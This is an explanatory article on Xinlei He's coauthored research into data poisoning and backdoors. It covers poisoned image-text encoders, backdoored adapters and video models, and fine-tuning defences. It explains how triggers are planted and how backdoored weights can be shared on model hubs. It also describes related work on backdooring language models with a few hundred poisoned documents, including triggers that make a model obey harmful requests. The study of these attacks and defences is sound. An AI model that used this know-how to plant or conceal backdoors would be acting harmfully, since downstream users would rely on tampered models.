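# Xinlei He's coauthored research on data poisoning and backdoors in multimodal and fine-tuned models

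## How tampered data and models can carry hidden behaviour

Xinlei He is a computer scientist who works on trustworthy machine learning, meaning the security, privacy and safety of systems that learn from data. According to his website, he finished his doctorate in 2023 under Yang Zhang at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) as an assistant professor in February 2024. He appears to have left Guangzhou since then, although his website still lists that post. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists him at Wuhan University's Institute for Math and AI in March 2026, and *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a Wuhan University email address for him that June.

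Four of Xinlei He's papers deal with tampering with a model or the data it learns from. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, describes attacks that plant false associations in models that match images with text. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tests further training as a way to remove hidden behaviour from image classifiers. He is second author of both. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect tampered add-ons for language models, and *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on models that trace objects through video. On these two later papers, he is fifth of eight authors and the corresponding author.

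Tampering is one of several topics in his research. His curriculum vitae, *Xinlei He — CV*, also lists papers on stealing models, working out whose records a model was trained on, and hateful memes. It includes one more poisoning paper, with Tianshuo Cong as first author, about models that keep adapting after deployment.

### Training, encoders and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning of image classifiers, write the search like this:

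Θ* = argmin over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input such as a photograph, zᵢ is its correct label, F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, and the loss L measures how far the network's output is from the label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so a training program moves the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Every example adds one term to the sum. The formula treats planted examples the same as genuine ones, which makes the attacks described below possible.

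Many systems combine an encoder with a smaller network. The encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The smaller network then uses the embedding for a task such as sorting photographs into classes. A multimodal encoder is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP is the best-known example. An image search engine can use such a pair to compute the embedding of a text query and return the pictures whose embeddings are closest to it.

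Gu and colleagues estimate that training a large network from scratch takes weeks of computation on many processors, while someone who starts from a working network needs a few hours on a single graphics processor. Continuing to train an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset, is called fine-tuning.

A model built on an encoder can be written as g(E(x)), where E is the encoder and g is the final layer or small classifier on top. Users commonly either freeze E and train only a new g, which takes little compute, or train E and g together, which takes more but often gives better results. The choice matters a great deal for security, because freezing E preserves whatever an attacker has put into it, while training the whole model at least disturbs it. Sha and colleagues point out that attacks on encoders normally assume the user freezes the encoder, although in practice people often fine-tune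 it as well.

### Poisoning, backdoors and where they overlap

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) traces the first cases to attacks in 2006 on software that wrote signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, word or phrase. The model handles all other inputs normally.

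An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks 100 pictures from classes such as dogs, ships and frogs, stamps a small white square in the corner of each, relabels them all "aeroplane" and puts them back. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered, is 100/10,000, or 1%.

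During training, a network that ignored the square would get nearly all of the 100 stamped pictures wrong, because nothing else in them matches their labels. A network that labels any picture with the square "aeroplane" and sorts the rest by their content gets all 10,000 right, so its loss is lower. The square is also easy to learn because it looks the same every time. Training therefore pushes the weights towards a network that labels a plain photograph of a dog "dog" but labels the same photograph "aeroplane" when the white square is added.

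In symbols, let f be the trained model, t the operation that adds the trigger, and c the class the attacker wants. The backdoor's goal is

f(t(x)) = c

for any image x, while f(x) remains the correct label when the trigger is absent.

Gu and colleagues explain how a network can carry hidden behaviour by describing two networks side by side. One does the intended job, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer changes the output when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user decides the architecture, but an ordinary network has room for both functions in one set of weights and learns them from poisoned training data. In their experiments, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign was enough to trigger the backdoor in a classifier of US street signs, and the tampering reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point.

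The white square is a crude trigger, and a person looking through the training set might notice a frog labelled "aeroplane". In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe subtler triggers that blend faintly into the whole picture, bend it slightly, or differ from one image to the next. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned images keep plausible labels, and the attacker targets the network's internal representations instead of changing the labels.

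Poisoning is a way of tampering, and a backdoor is one possible result. Someone who posts pictures of aeroplanes with captions about sheep, hoping that a search engine will later return aeroplanes for sheep, is poisoning data. This isn't a backdoor, because it needs no special trigger and any innocent user who searches for "sheep" will set it off. The white square example is both poisoning and a backdoor. An attacker who has the model file can also write a backdoor directly into the weights without touching any training data, which NIST classes as model poisoning.

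An attack that uses a trigger also requires more of the attacker later. NIST notes that backdoor poisoning requires control over both some of the training data and the inputs at the time of use. In the stop sign example, someone has to put the note on the sign, whereas the attacker who supplied the sheep captions has nothing more to do once the data is in place.

### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, with y as the correct label:

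clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(t(x)) = c]

The attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, and either one alone is easy to get. A model that answers "aeroplane" to every picture has an attack success rate of 1, but in a balanced ten-class task its clean accuracy is 0.1, so nobody would use it. An untampered model has high clean accuracy but no backdoor.

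In the attack that Gu and colleagues describe, the user tests the model on held-out examples that the trainer has never had, and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a target. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning a tenth of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They think the user would probably detect that attack, since the damage shows on any held-out set. A backdoor passes the same check because the held-out pictures have no white squares on them. A good score on ordinary test data is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, since a competent attacker would have made sure the model scored well.

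The attack success rate also needs a baseline. In a balanced ten-class task, about a tenth of the test pictures are aeroplanes, so an accurate model with no backdoor will label about a tenth of them as aeroplanes, with or without the white square. A rate near 0.1 is therefore roughly what chance gives. Sha and colleagues reduce one backdoor's success rate to 0.081 on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and treat this as the level of clean samples.

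That reading depends on which pictures the tester counts. If the tester leaves out those that already belong to the attacker's class, chance level is far lower. A model with a clean accuracy of 0.93, whose mistakes fall evenly over the nine wrong classes, would label under 1% of the remaining pictures "aeroplane". A figure of 0.081 is therefore chance level only if the count includes the real aeroplanes. The number of classes also matters. With a hundred balanced classes, chance level is about 0.01, and 0.081 would suggest a backdoor that still partly works.

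A successful attack means something different for other tasks. For a model that outlines objects in a video, it may mean that the outline disappears when the trigger is in the frame.

### Three attackers

How much an attacker can do depends on their position in the process, and Xinlei He's coauthored papers cover three quite different positions.

An attacker who can only contribute data has the least control. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who posts pairs of pictures and texts on social media and waits for a model's owner to collect them from the internet. This attacker does not know the model's architecture or training settings and cannot control how training runs. The dataset is also so large that the attack has to work by poisoning a very small share of it. The attacker benefits because captions serve as labels, so there is no manual labelling step at which a person would catch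 a false one.

Someone who trains and releases a whole model can do much more. Gu and colleagues describe two cases, one in which a user sends data and an architecture to a hired trainer, and another in which a user downloads a finished model from a public collection. In either case, a malicious trainer can add poisoned examples, change the learning rate, or set weights by hand. The model only has to fit the expected architecture and be accurate enough to pass the user's check.

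Zhang and colleagues study an attack that spreads through downloaded models. The attacker fine-tunes a public video model on a dataset that contains triggered frames, using loss functions designed for the attack. The attacker then uploads only the weights to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, so a suspicious user has no dataset to inspect. The researchers argue that such an upload would look normal because training videos are often private or proprietary, and honest providers also publish weights without data.

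Someone in the third position releases an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a large model's behaviour and that people can share separately from the model. In LoRA, the most common kind, the large model's weight matrix W stays fixed, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

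Sun and colleagues note in *PEFTGuard* that this lets anyone with a consumer graphics card carry out the attack. Their attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, uploads the finished adapter and has no influence on what users do with it afterwards. The adapter must also perform its advertised task well, or people won't download it. Its backdoor affects only those who load it, whereas a backdoor in the base model can affect everything built on that model.

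These positions call for different defences. Inspecting and cleaning a dataset can stop a person who contributes bad examples, but not someone who delivers finished weights. Abbasi and colleagues point out that tampering with the weights may leave no trace in any training data. In that case, the user can examine only the model or adapter.

### One act of tampering, many users

These attacks are worth an attacker's effort because models are reused. When each organisation trained its own model on its own data, an attacker had to target each one separately. Now many systems start from the same few encoders and foundation models, the large pre-trained models that people adapt to their own tasks. Adapters are also widely shared. *PEFTGuard*, by Sun and colleagues, cites figures showing that Hugging Face held more than 10,000 of them by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. NIST concludes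 that organisations generally become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models.

The way one bad encoder spreads its backdoor is simple enough to write down. In BadEncoder, an attack that Sha and colleagues use as a test case, the attacker trains the encoder E so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as one chosen target picture x*, say a photograph of an aeroplane. Ordinary pictures keep the embeddings that a clean encoder would give them. Now let a user freeze E and train a classifier g on top, with perfectly clean data. If g recognises the aeroplane in x*, then

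g(E(t(x))) ≈ g(E(x*)) = aeroplane

The attacker never had to meet this user or see their data. The same reasoning applies to the next user's classifier, as long as it has a class that fits x* and recognises the target picture correctly. None of these users trained their classifiers carelessly.

Gu and colleagues had already seen a backdoor carry over through frozen layers. They froze the earlier layers of their backdoored US street sign classifier and retrained only the last ones to recognise Swedish signs. The Swedish classifier's accuracy was 25% worse on average when the original trigger was in the picture.

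Both the argument and that experiment depend on E staying frozen. If a user fine-tunes the whole model, E changes, and the embeddings of triggered pictures may drift away from that of x*. How far they drift would have to be measured experimentally.

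## Poisoning image-and-text encoders with mismatched captions

CLIP learned to match pictures with text by training on 400 million pairs collected from the internet. Yang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker adds a few mismatched pairs, such as pictures of aeroplanes captioned as sheep.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP trains on one batch of image-text pairs at a time. For each batch, the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A batch of 128 pairs gives 16,384 similarities, of which 128 belong to real pairs and 16,256 to images and texts that were not paired in the batch. Training raises the similarities of the real pairs and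 lowers the rest.

Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of image i and text j. The standard loss, which Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, write out in full, is

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) − log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The fraction on the left is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image i, out of all N texts in the batch. The fraction on the right is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for text i, out of all N images. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues learn τ during training but cap the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable.

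Yang and colleagues print a simpler formula:

L = −Σᵢ sᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ sᵢⱼ

They describe the loss as the standard symmetric cross-entropy, but their formula leaves out the exponentials, the logarithms and the temperature. Without these, every training pair would affect the weights equally strongly, whereas in the standard loss the effect depends on how wrong the model is. If pᵢ is the probability of the correct text for image i, the derivative of the left-hand term with respect to the pair's similarity score sᵢᵢ is (pᵢ − 1)/τ. When CLIP already matches a photograph with its caption, pᵢ is close to 1 and the pair changes the weights very little. An aeroplane with the caption "a lamb on the grass" starts with pᵢ close to 0, so its effect is nearly as strong as possible. This helps to explain how a few false pairs can affect a model that has been trained on many true ones.

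### From classifying images to searching for them

Carlini and Terzis (2021) had already shown in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that such models are easy to poison. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and used them to classify images by comparing each image's embedding with those of short class descriptions. With three poisoned examples, they could make a model assign a chosen image to a chosen one of 1,000 classes 40% of the time. With 300 images that carried a small checkerboard patch, they planted a backdoor that worked about half the time.

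Both attacks target the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis say they also confirmed an attack on the text encoder, but they give no results for it. Yang and colleagues examine the text encoder too. They study image search and measure the effect on each encoder separately.

Ordinary sentences such as "A white sheep and a black sheep in a field" retrieve the aeroplanes, and so do sentences about lambs. The attack comes in three versions:

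- **One target image.** The attacker pairs many sentences about sheep with a single picture of an aeroplane. The poisoned data has the same form as in Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single image, but the test runs in the other direction. They checked whether the image ends up in the false class, while Yang and colleagues check whether new sentences about sheep retrieve the image.
- **One target class.** The attacker pairs sentences about sheep with various pictures of aeroplanes. The test uses sentences and pictures that were not in the training data, so the model has to have learned a general link between the two classes.
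- **Several class pairs.** The attacker plants two or more such links at once, for example from sheep to aeroplanes and from sofas to birds.

### How much poison the attack used

One of the two collections used in the main experiments combines Flickr30k, which has 158,915 image-text pairs, with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 photographs in 20 classes with five captions each. Together they hold about 161,000 training pairs. The attacker adds 125 false pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.08%. Training makes ten passes through the data in batches of 128. Each pass takes about 1,260 batches, so roughly one batch in ten contains a false pair.

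The other collection, COCO, has about 597,000 training pairs. The attacker adds 1,420 false pairs that link boats to dogs, a rate of 0.24%.

In every experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained CLIP model on poisoned data. An attacker who posts image-caption pairs on social media could poison the data for either pre-training or fine-tuning, but the results apply directly only to an organisation that fine-tunes CLIP on a moderately large collection of its own. Poisoning 0.08% of CLIP's original 400 million training pairs would take more than 300,000 mismatched pairs.

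### What the searches returned

Hit@K and MinRank measure the attack's success. Hit@K is the share of queries for which at least one target image appears in the first K results. MinRank is the rank of the highest-ranked target image, averaged over the queries, so a lower number means a more successful attack. Both depend on the size of the gallery, the set of images the system searches. The PASCAL gallery has 500 images, 25 of them of aeroplanes. The COCO gallery has 3,900 images, with 50 from each class.

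| Attack | Planted link | Hit@10, baseline → poisoned | MinRank, baseline → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | sheep → aeroplane (PASCAL) | 0.032 → 0.968 | 79.2 → 2.2 |
| One image | boat → dog (COCO) | 0.036 → 0.784 | 153.9 → 12.7 |
| One class | sheep → aeroplane (PASCAL) | 0.200 → 0.936 | 51.0 → 2.2 |
| One class | boat → dog (COCO) | 0.116 → 0.516 | 123.1 → 15.3 |
| Two pairs | sheep → aeroplane (PASCAL) | 0.216 → 0.976 | 46.6 → 2.2 |
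| Two pairs | sofa → bird (PASCAL) | 0.208 → 0.552 | 33.9 → 12.8 |
| Two pairs | boat → dog (COCO) | 0.120 → 0.604 | 125.4 → 13.9 |
| Two pairs | zebra → train (COCO) | 0.032 → 0.516 | 288.5 → 12.8 |

The baseline uses randomly chosen texts instead of texts about sheep or boats, and some of them are about aeroplanes, which raises its scores. When Yang and colleagues ran the sheep sentences through the original CLIP model, Hit@10 was only 0.032, so the attack had a larger effect than the rise from 0.200 suggests. The higher baseline also explains why Hit@1 on COCO seems to fall from 0.024 to 0.012 after poisoning. With boat sentences, the original model scored 0.004, so the attack did raise Hit@1, but only from one query in 250 to three.

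The poisoned model still gave reasonable answers to most sheep queries. Hit@1 for the one-class attack on PASCAL was 0.280, so something other than an aeroplane came first in 72% of these searches. On ordinary searches, Hit@10 for finding the correct image was 0.968, compared with 0.971 for a model fine-tuned on clean data, so a routine quality check would probably miss the attack.

COCO looks much harder to attack, even at three times the poisoning rate, partly because its gallery is larger. A MinRank of 15.3 among 3,900 images and one of 2.2 among 500 both put the best-ranked target image in the top 0.4 to 0.5%. Still, a user who looks only at the first ten results would see far fewer planted images in the larger gallery.

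The planted link also carries over to other data, so an attacker doesn't need pictures from the collection that the victim will later search. Yang and colleagues poisoned a model on Visual Genome, a separate collection from which they took about 540,000 pairs. Visual Genome has no class labels, so they found sheep and aeroplanes by searching the captions for words such as "lamb" and "jet". On the PASCAL gallery, this model reached a Hit@10 of 0.960 and a MinRank of 2.0.

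Yang and colleagues also tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes. Most gave a MinRank of around 10 or better, but attacks targeting the class "person" did worse. Many photographs with other labels show people, including a "dining table" picture of a family in a restaurant. Yang and colleagues think these pictures dilute the poisoned data. The scoring may also contribute, since a search that returns the restaurant picture counts as a miss.

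### Which encoder is more vulnerable?

Training can lower the loss on a false pair by moving the embedding of the sheep sentence towards that of the aeroplane image, or the image's embedding towards the sentence's. Carlini and Terzis wanted to change the image encoder, so they paired their image with many different captions, because it is easier for training to move one image embedding than many caption embeddings.

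Yang and colleagues tested the two routes by freezing one encoder during the poisoned fine-tuning. They repeated the PASCAL experiment five times and got these averages:

| Encoders that could change | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.208 | 0.958 | 2.4 |
| Image only | 0.130 | 0.955 | 2.8 |
| Text only | 0.251 | 0.883 | 3.8 |

Poisoning only the image encoder gives the better MinRank, while poisoning only the text encoder more often ranks an aeroplane first. Single runs on COCO show the same pattern, though the Hit@1 difference there is only eight queries against two. Poisoning either encoder alone achieves most of the attack's effect, so freezing one of them is a weak defence.

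Yang and colleagues also compare how far the embeddings of test images and texts move between a clean model and a poisoned one, but the paper contradicts itself about which move more. In the main text, they conclude that images do. A check with one caption per image supports this, with average cosine distances of 0.047 for images and 0.044 for texts on PASCAL, and 0.064 and 0.047 on COCO. But in five repeated runs on the full Flickr and PASCAL data, texts moved more, by 0.103 against 0.094, and they report in the appendix that this difference is statistically significant. Both the preprint and the version published at ICML contain this contradiction.

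Even if the distances agreed, they would not settle the question, because they average over all test images and texts, most of which have nothing to do with sheep or aeroplanes. A large general shift does not necessarily help the attacker. The frozen-encoder runs measure the attack directly and show that both encoders are vulnerable, with somewhat different effects.

### Filtering the data or fine-tuning the model

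Yang and colleagues propose one defence for use before training and one for use after it. Before training, the model's owner can use an existing CLIP model to compare the image and text in each pair and discard pairs that are too far apart. The researchers tested this with a different CLIP model from the one under attack, and set the threshold at a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.80, because distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned ones. After filtering, the one-class attack on PASCAL had a Hit@10 of 0.016 and a MinRank of 49.6, and ordinary searches worked as well as before.

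This filter depends on a scoring model that the owner can trust. If that model had learned from the same poisoned web pages, it might rate pictures of aeroplanes as a good match for sentences about sheep and let those pairs through. Choosing the threshold is also harder in practice, because Yang and colleagues suggest labelling a random sample by hand, and at a poisoning rate of 0.08% a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain less than one poisoned pair on average. They also don't report how many genuine pairs the filter removed.

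After training, the owner can fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data. Doing this with Visual Genome cut Hit@10 from 0.936 to 0.032 within 50 steps (about 6,400 pairs) of the 2,110 in a full pass. Visual Genome contains correctly captioned sheep and aeroplanes, which contradict the planted link. A clean dataset without sheep might work less well.

Hit@10 depended heavily on the learning rate. After five passes, it was 0.048 at a rate of 10⁻⁵, 0.008 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.472 at 10⁻³. Yang and colleagues treat the last figure as a partial success for the defence. However, a randomly ordered gallery would have an aeroplane in the first ten results about 40% of the time. The high learning rate may simply have damaged the model's embeddings, and the paper doesn't report the ordinary search scores at that rate needed to check this.

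### Later attacks on CLIP

Both defences work because a caption about sheep plainly doesn't match a picture of an aeroplane. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor without that weakness. They adjust a visual trigger until pictures containing it already have embeddings close to those of the target text and of real pictures of the target, such as bananas. Planting the backdoor then takes only small changes to the model's weights, and later fine-tuning on real pictures of bananas conflicts little with it.

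In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks and defences. They adapted Yang and colleagues' attack to image classification and set the poisoning rate at 0.5%, so their figures are not directly comparable with the search results above. Without a defence, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 17.8% of images and BadCLIP on 98.9%. CleanCLIP, a 2023 method that fine-tunes on clean pairs with an additional loss, reduced the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack to zero but that of BadCLIP only to 89.6%. Fine-tuning therefore still works against simple mismatched captions, but a more careful attacker can evade it.

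The filter also did less well in Chen and colleagues' tests than in the original experiments. It scored a random poisoned pair from Yang and colleagues' attack as more suspicious than a random clean pair 99% of the time, but catching every poisoned pair would have meant discarding 55% of the clean data.

A looser threshold keeps more data but lets some poisoned pairs through. In another of their tests, the filter caught 88% to 94% of the poisoned pairs from five backdoor attacks. Chen and colleagues used Conceptual Captions, which has about 3.3 million pairs. If 0.5% of them were poisoned, or 16,500 pairs, a filter that misses 6% to 12% would leave roughly 1,000 to 2,000. That is several times the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor that worked half the time on the same collection.

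Newer defences did better in the same comparison. InverTune, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then tunes the model against it, cut BadCLIP's success rate to 0.5%. Chen and colleagues' filter cut it to 0.3%. Across nine attacks, the filter had to discard an average of 5.8% of clean pairs to catch all the poisoned ones. It also examines the captions separately from the images, because an attacker's captions tend to resemble one another. When the researchers attacked their own filter with more varied captions and a better trigger, it had to discard 11.4% of clean pairs.

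A newer attack, *BadCLIP++* by Liang, Jing and colleagues, inserts a phrase about the target into the picture's real caption, so that the text still partly fits the picture. They report a success rate above 99.9% against nineteen defences, with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. They assume a stronger attacker than someone who only posts pictures online, one who may also control the training itself. Chen and colleagues tested the 2024 attack but not this one.

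Some defenders cannot apply these remedies. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that many products use CLIP as a frozen component, which leaves defenders without its weights or clean data to test it with.

### Poisoning rate or number of poisoned pairs?

Yang and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset protects against the attack. They ran it on all of COCO, half of it and a quarter of it, and found no connection between dataset size and the attack's success. But they held the poisoning rate at 0.24%, so the number of false pairs shrank with the dataset, from 1,420 to about 355. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether about 355 pairs, which were enough for the quarter-size dataset, would also be enough for all of COCO.

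Answering that requires fixing the number of poisoned examples and varying the amount of clean data, as Carlini and Terzis did for their backdoor. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it remained effective up to about a million pairs and then weakened.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using data that included some documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

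The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the poisoning rate in fine-tuning, which is closer to what Yang and colleagues did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. A poisoning rate can therefore make an attack look harder than it is. For example, 0.08% of 400 million pairs is 320,000, but an attacker may need only a few hundred, which can be produced in an afternoon.

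This is less certain for the sheep and the aeroplanes. A backdoor's trigger is rare or absent in clean data, so more clean data adds almost nothing that contradicts the backdoor. But sentences about sheep are common, and a larger dataset contains more of them paired with pictures of real sheep. Each of those pairs works against the planted link between sheep and aeroplanes, so an attack without a trigger may need more false pairs as the dataset grows. Running Yang and colleagues' attack with 125 false pairs and a growing number of clean ones would test this.

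## Removing backdoors from image models by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning CLIP on correctly captioned pictures removed the planted link between sheep and aeroplanes. A backdoor in an image classifier may be harder to remove this way, because clean pictures don't contain the trigger. Two well-known defences therefore add a step to fine-tuning, which their developers argued is not enough on its own. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, deletes neurons that clean pictures barely activate and then fine-tunes what is left. Neural Attention Distillation, from 2021, uses a separately fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the fine-tuning.

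In December 2022, Sha and colleagues argued instead that fine-tuning with a suitable learning rate removes backdoors by itself, keeps the model accurate and needs less computation than the alternatives.

### Three ways to reuse a model

Sha and colleagues call fine-tuning a "zero-cost" defence in two cases where users would do it anyway. One is building on an encoder, where the user adds a small classifier and can train the two together. The other is moving a classifier to a new task, where the user replaces its final layer and then trains the whole network on new pictures.

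Someone who downloads a finished classifier and uses it as received would not otherwise fine-tune it, so removing a backdoor by fine-tuning requires extra work and clean data. Sha and colleagues assume that this user has a clean copy of the whole original training set, for example because the user supplied the data to a hired trainer.

They tested six attacks on five image datasets, with a poisoning rate of 10%. BadNets stamps a fixed, visible pattern on the image, and Blended mixes a faint second image into it. WaNet warps the image slightly, Inputaware generates a different trigger for each image, and LF makes the trigger hard to detect in the image's frequency spectrum. The sixth attack, BadEncoder, applies only to encoders.

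### How super-fine-tuning works

Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ − ε∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on clean pictures and ε is the learning rate. A backdoored model already classifies clean pictures well, so the gradient ∇L is small, and with a small ε the weights hardly move. A large ε moves them much further, which can destroy the backdoor but also damages the model's ordinary abilities. Later steps on clean pictures restore those abilities without restoring the backdoor.

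Sha and colleagues saw this trade-off when they fine-tuned with fixed learning rates. At a rate of 0.0001, the backdoors remained after 100 epochs, or full passes through the data. At 0.001, they faded over 100 epochs. At 0.1, they disappeared within one epoch, but accuracy on clean pictures dropped.

Super-fine-tuning combines high and low rates:

1. The learning rate starts at a base of 0.0003 and rises in a straight line to a peak of 0.1.
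2. It drops back to the base, and the cycle repeats for about ten epochs.
3. The peak then falls to 0.001, and the rate moves between 0.0003 and 0.001 for the remaining epochs.

Sha and colleagues set the number of iterations to 500. If that is the length of one rise, the learning rate at step k is

ε(k) = 0.0003 + 0.0997 × k/500

The learning rate rises linearly from 0.0003 at the start to 0.1 at step 500. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, or 196 batches of 256, so the rise would take about two and a half epochs. The high peak rate erases the backdoor, and the lower rates before and after it let the model recover. In the last phase, the rate is low enough to improve accuracy without changing the weights much.

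### What fine-tuning removed

The table shows one example from each setting.

| Use of the model | Attack | Success rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder reused for STL10 | BadEncoder | 0.998 | 0.127 (1 epoch) | – |
| Classifier moved to CIFAR10 | BadNets | 0.945 | 0.221 (100 epochs) | 0.096 (3 epochs) |
| CIFAR10 classifier used as received | Blended | 0.998 | 0.978 (100 epochs) | 0.081 |

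With the tampered encoder unfrozen, one epoch of training, about 15 seconds on a single processor, brought BadEncoder's success rate close to chance level for ten classes. BadEncoder was also less reliable than its reputation suggested. When Sha and colleagues trained the encoder on STL10 and reused it for CIFAR10, the attack succeeded on only 0.2% of pictures even with the encoder frozen.

The Blended result is the most striking, but the experiment mainly compares learning rates. Ordinary fine-tuning reused the rate from the original training, which one passage of the paper gives as 0.001 and another implies was 0.0001. Both values are at least 100 times lower than the peak rate in super-fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning at a low learning rate fails, which is a narrower claim than the one made for Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation.

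Sha and colleagues also compared super-fine-tuning with six other defences on classifiers used as received, and it generally gave the lowest attack success rate and the highest clean accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to isolate poisoned examples and unlearn them, left BadNets with an attack success rate of 0.896 on CIFAR10. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, was the only other method to stop Blended on CIFAR10, but it failed to detect Inputaware, LF and WaNet. It was also slower than super-fine-tuning, taking 0.997 GPU hours against BadNets on CIFAR100 compared with 0.147.

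The paper gives BadNets' attack success rate on CIFAR10 after super-fine-tuning as 0.069 in one place, 0.073 in another and 0.009 in a third. All three are low, so the discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but small differences between defences are weak evidence that one works better than another.

Independent comparisons have not settled that ranking. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran 122,236 experiments with sixteen defences and found that most newer methods did not clearly improve on two early ones. Their survey does not cover super-fine-tuning. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, by Song, Song and colleagues (2026), cites *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, which found large differences in how researchers test them. These differences make results from separate papers hard to compare.

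### How much clean data it needs

A user who has the whole clean training set could train a new model instead of fine-tuning the backdoored one. Sha and colleagues report that 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR10 took 0.617 GPU hours, so the 200 epochs of their original training would take roughly 1.2 hours. Super-fine-tuning took 0.089 hours, a saving that would matter more for a large model.

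The method is more useful to someone with only part of the data. With 20% of the CIFAR10 training set, super-fine-tuning still cut Blended's success rate to 0.044, but with 10%, or 5,000 images, the rate stayed at 0.954. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 fixed most of these failures. On CIFAR100, for example, it cut Blended's success rate from 0.988 to 0.004. It also lowered accuracy, from 0.919 to 0.881 for the Blended model on CIFAR10.

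In practice, the user has to choose this peak without knowing the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate. Because they would notice a drop in clean accuracy but not a surviving backdoor, they may be tempted to choose a peak that is too low.

### Lower poisoning rates

Sha and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% throughout. This is realistic for someone who trains and releases a model, but someone who only contributes data to a large collection will rarely control a tenth of it.

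In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20% on CIFAR10. Ordinary fine-tuning worked at rates of 10% or more. It failed at 5% or less against BadNets, Blended and SSBA, an attack that uses a different faint trigger for each picture. It still worked at 5% against Label-Consistent, a clean-label attack, but failed at lower rates.

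The results at a poisoning rate of 1% were:

| Attack | Success rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.83% | 0.01% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 82.36% | 0.19% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 30.16% | 0.56% |
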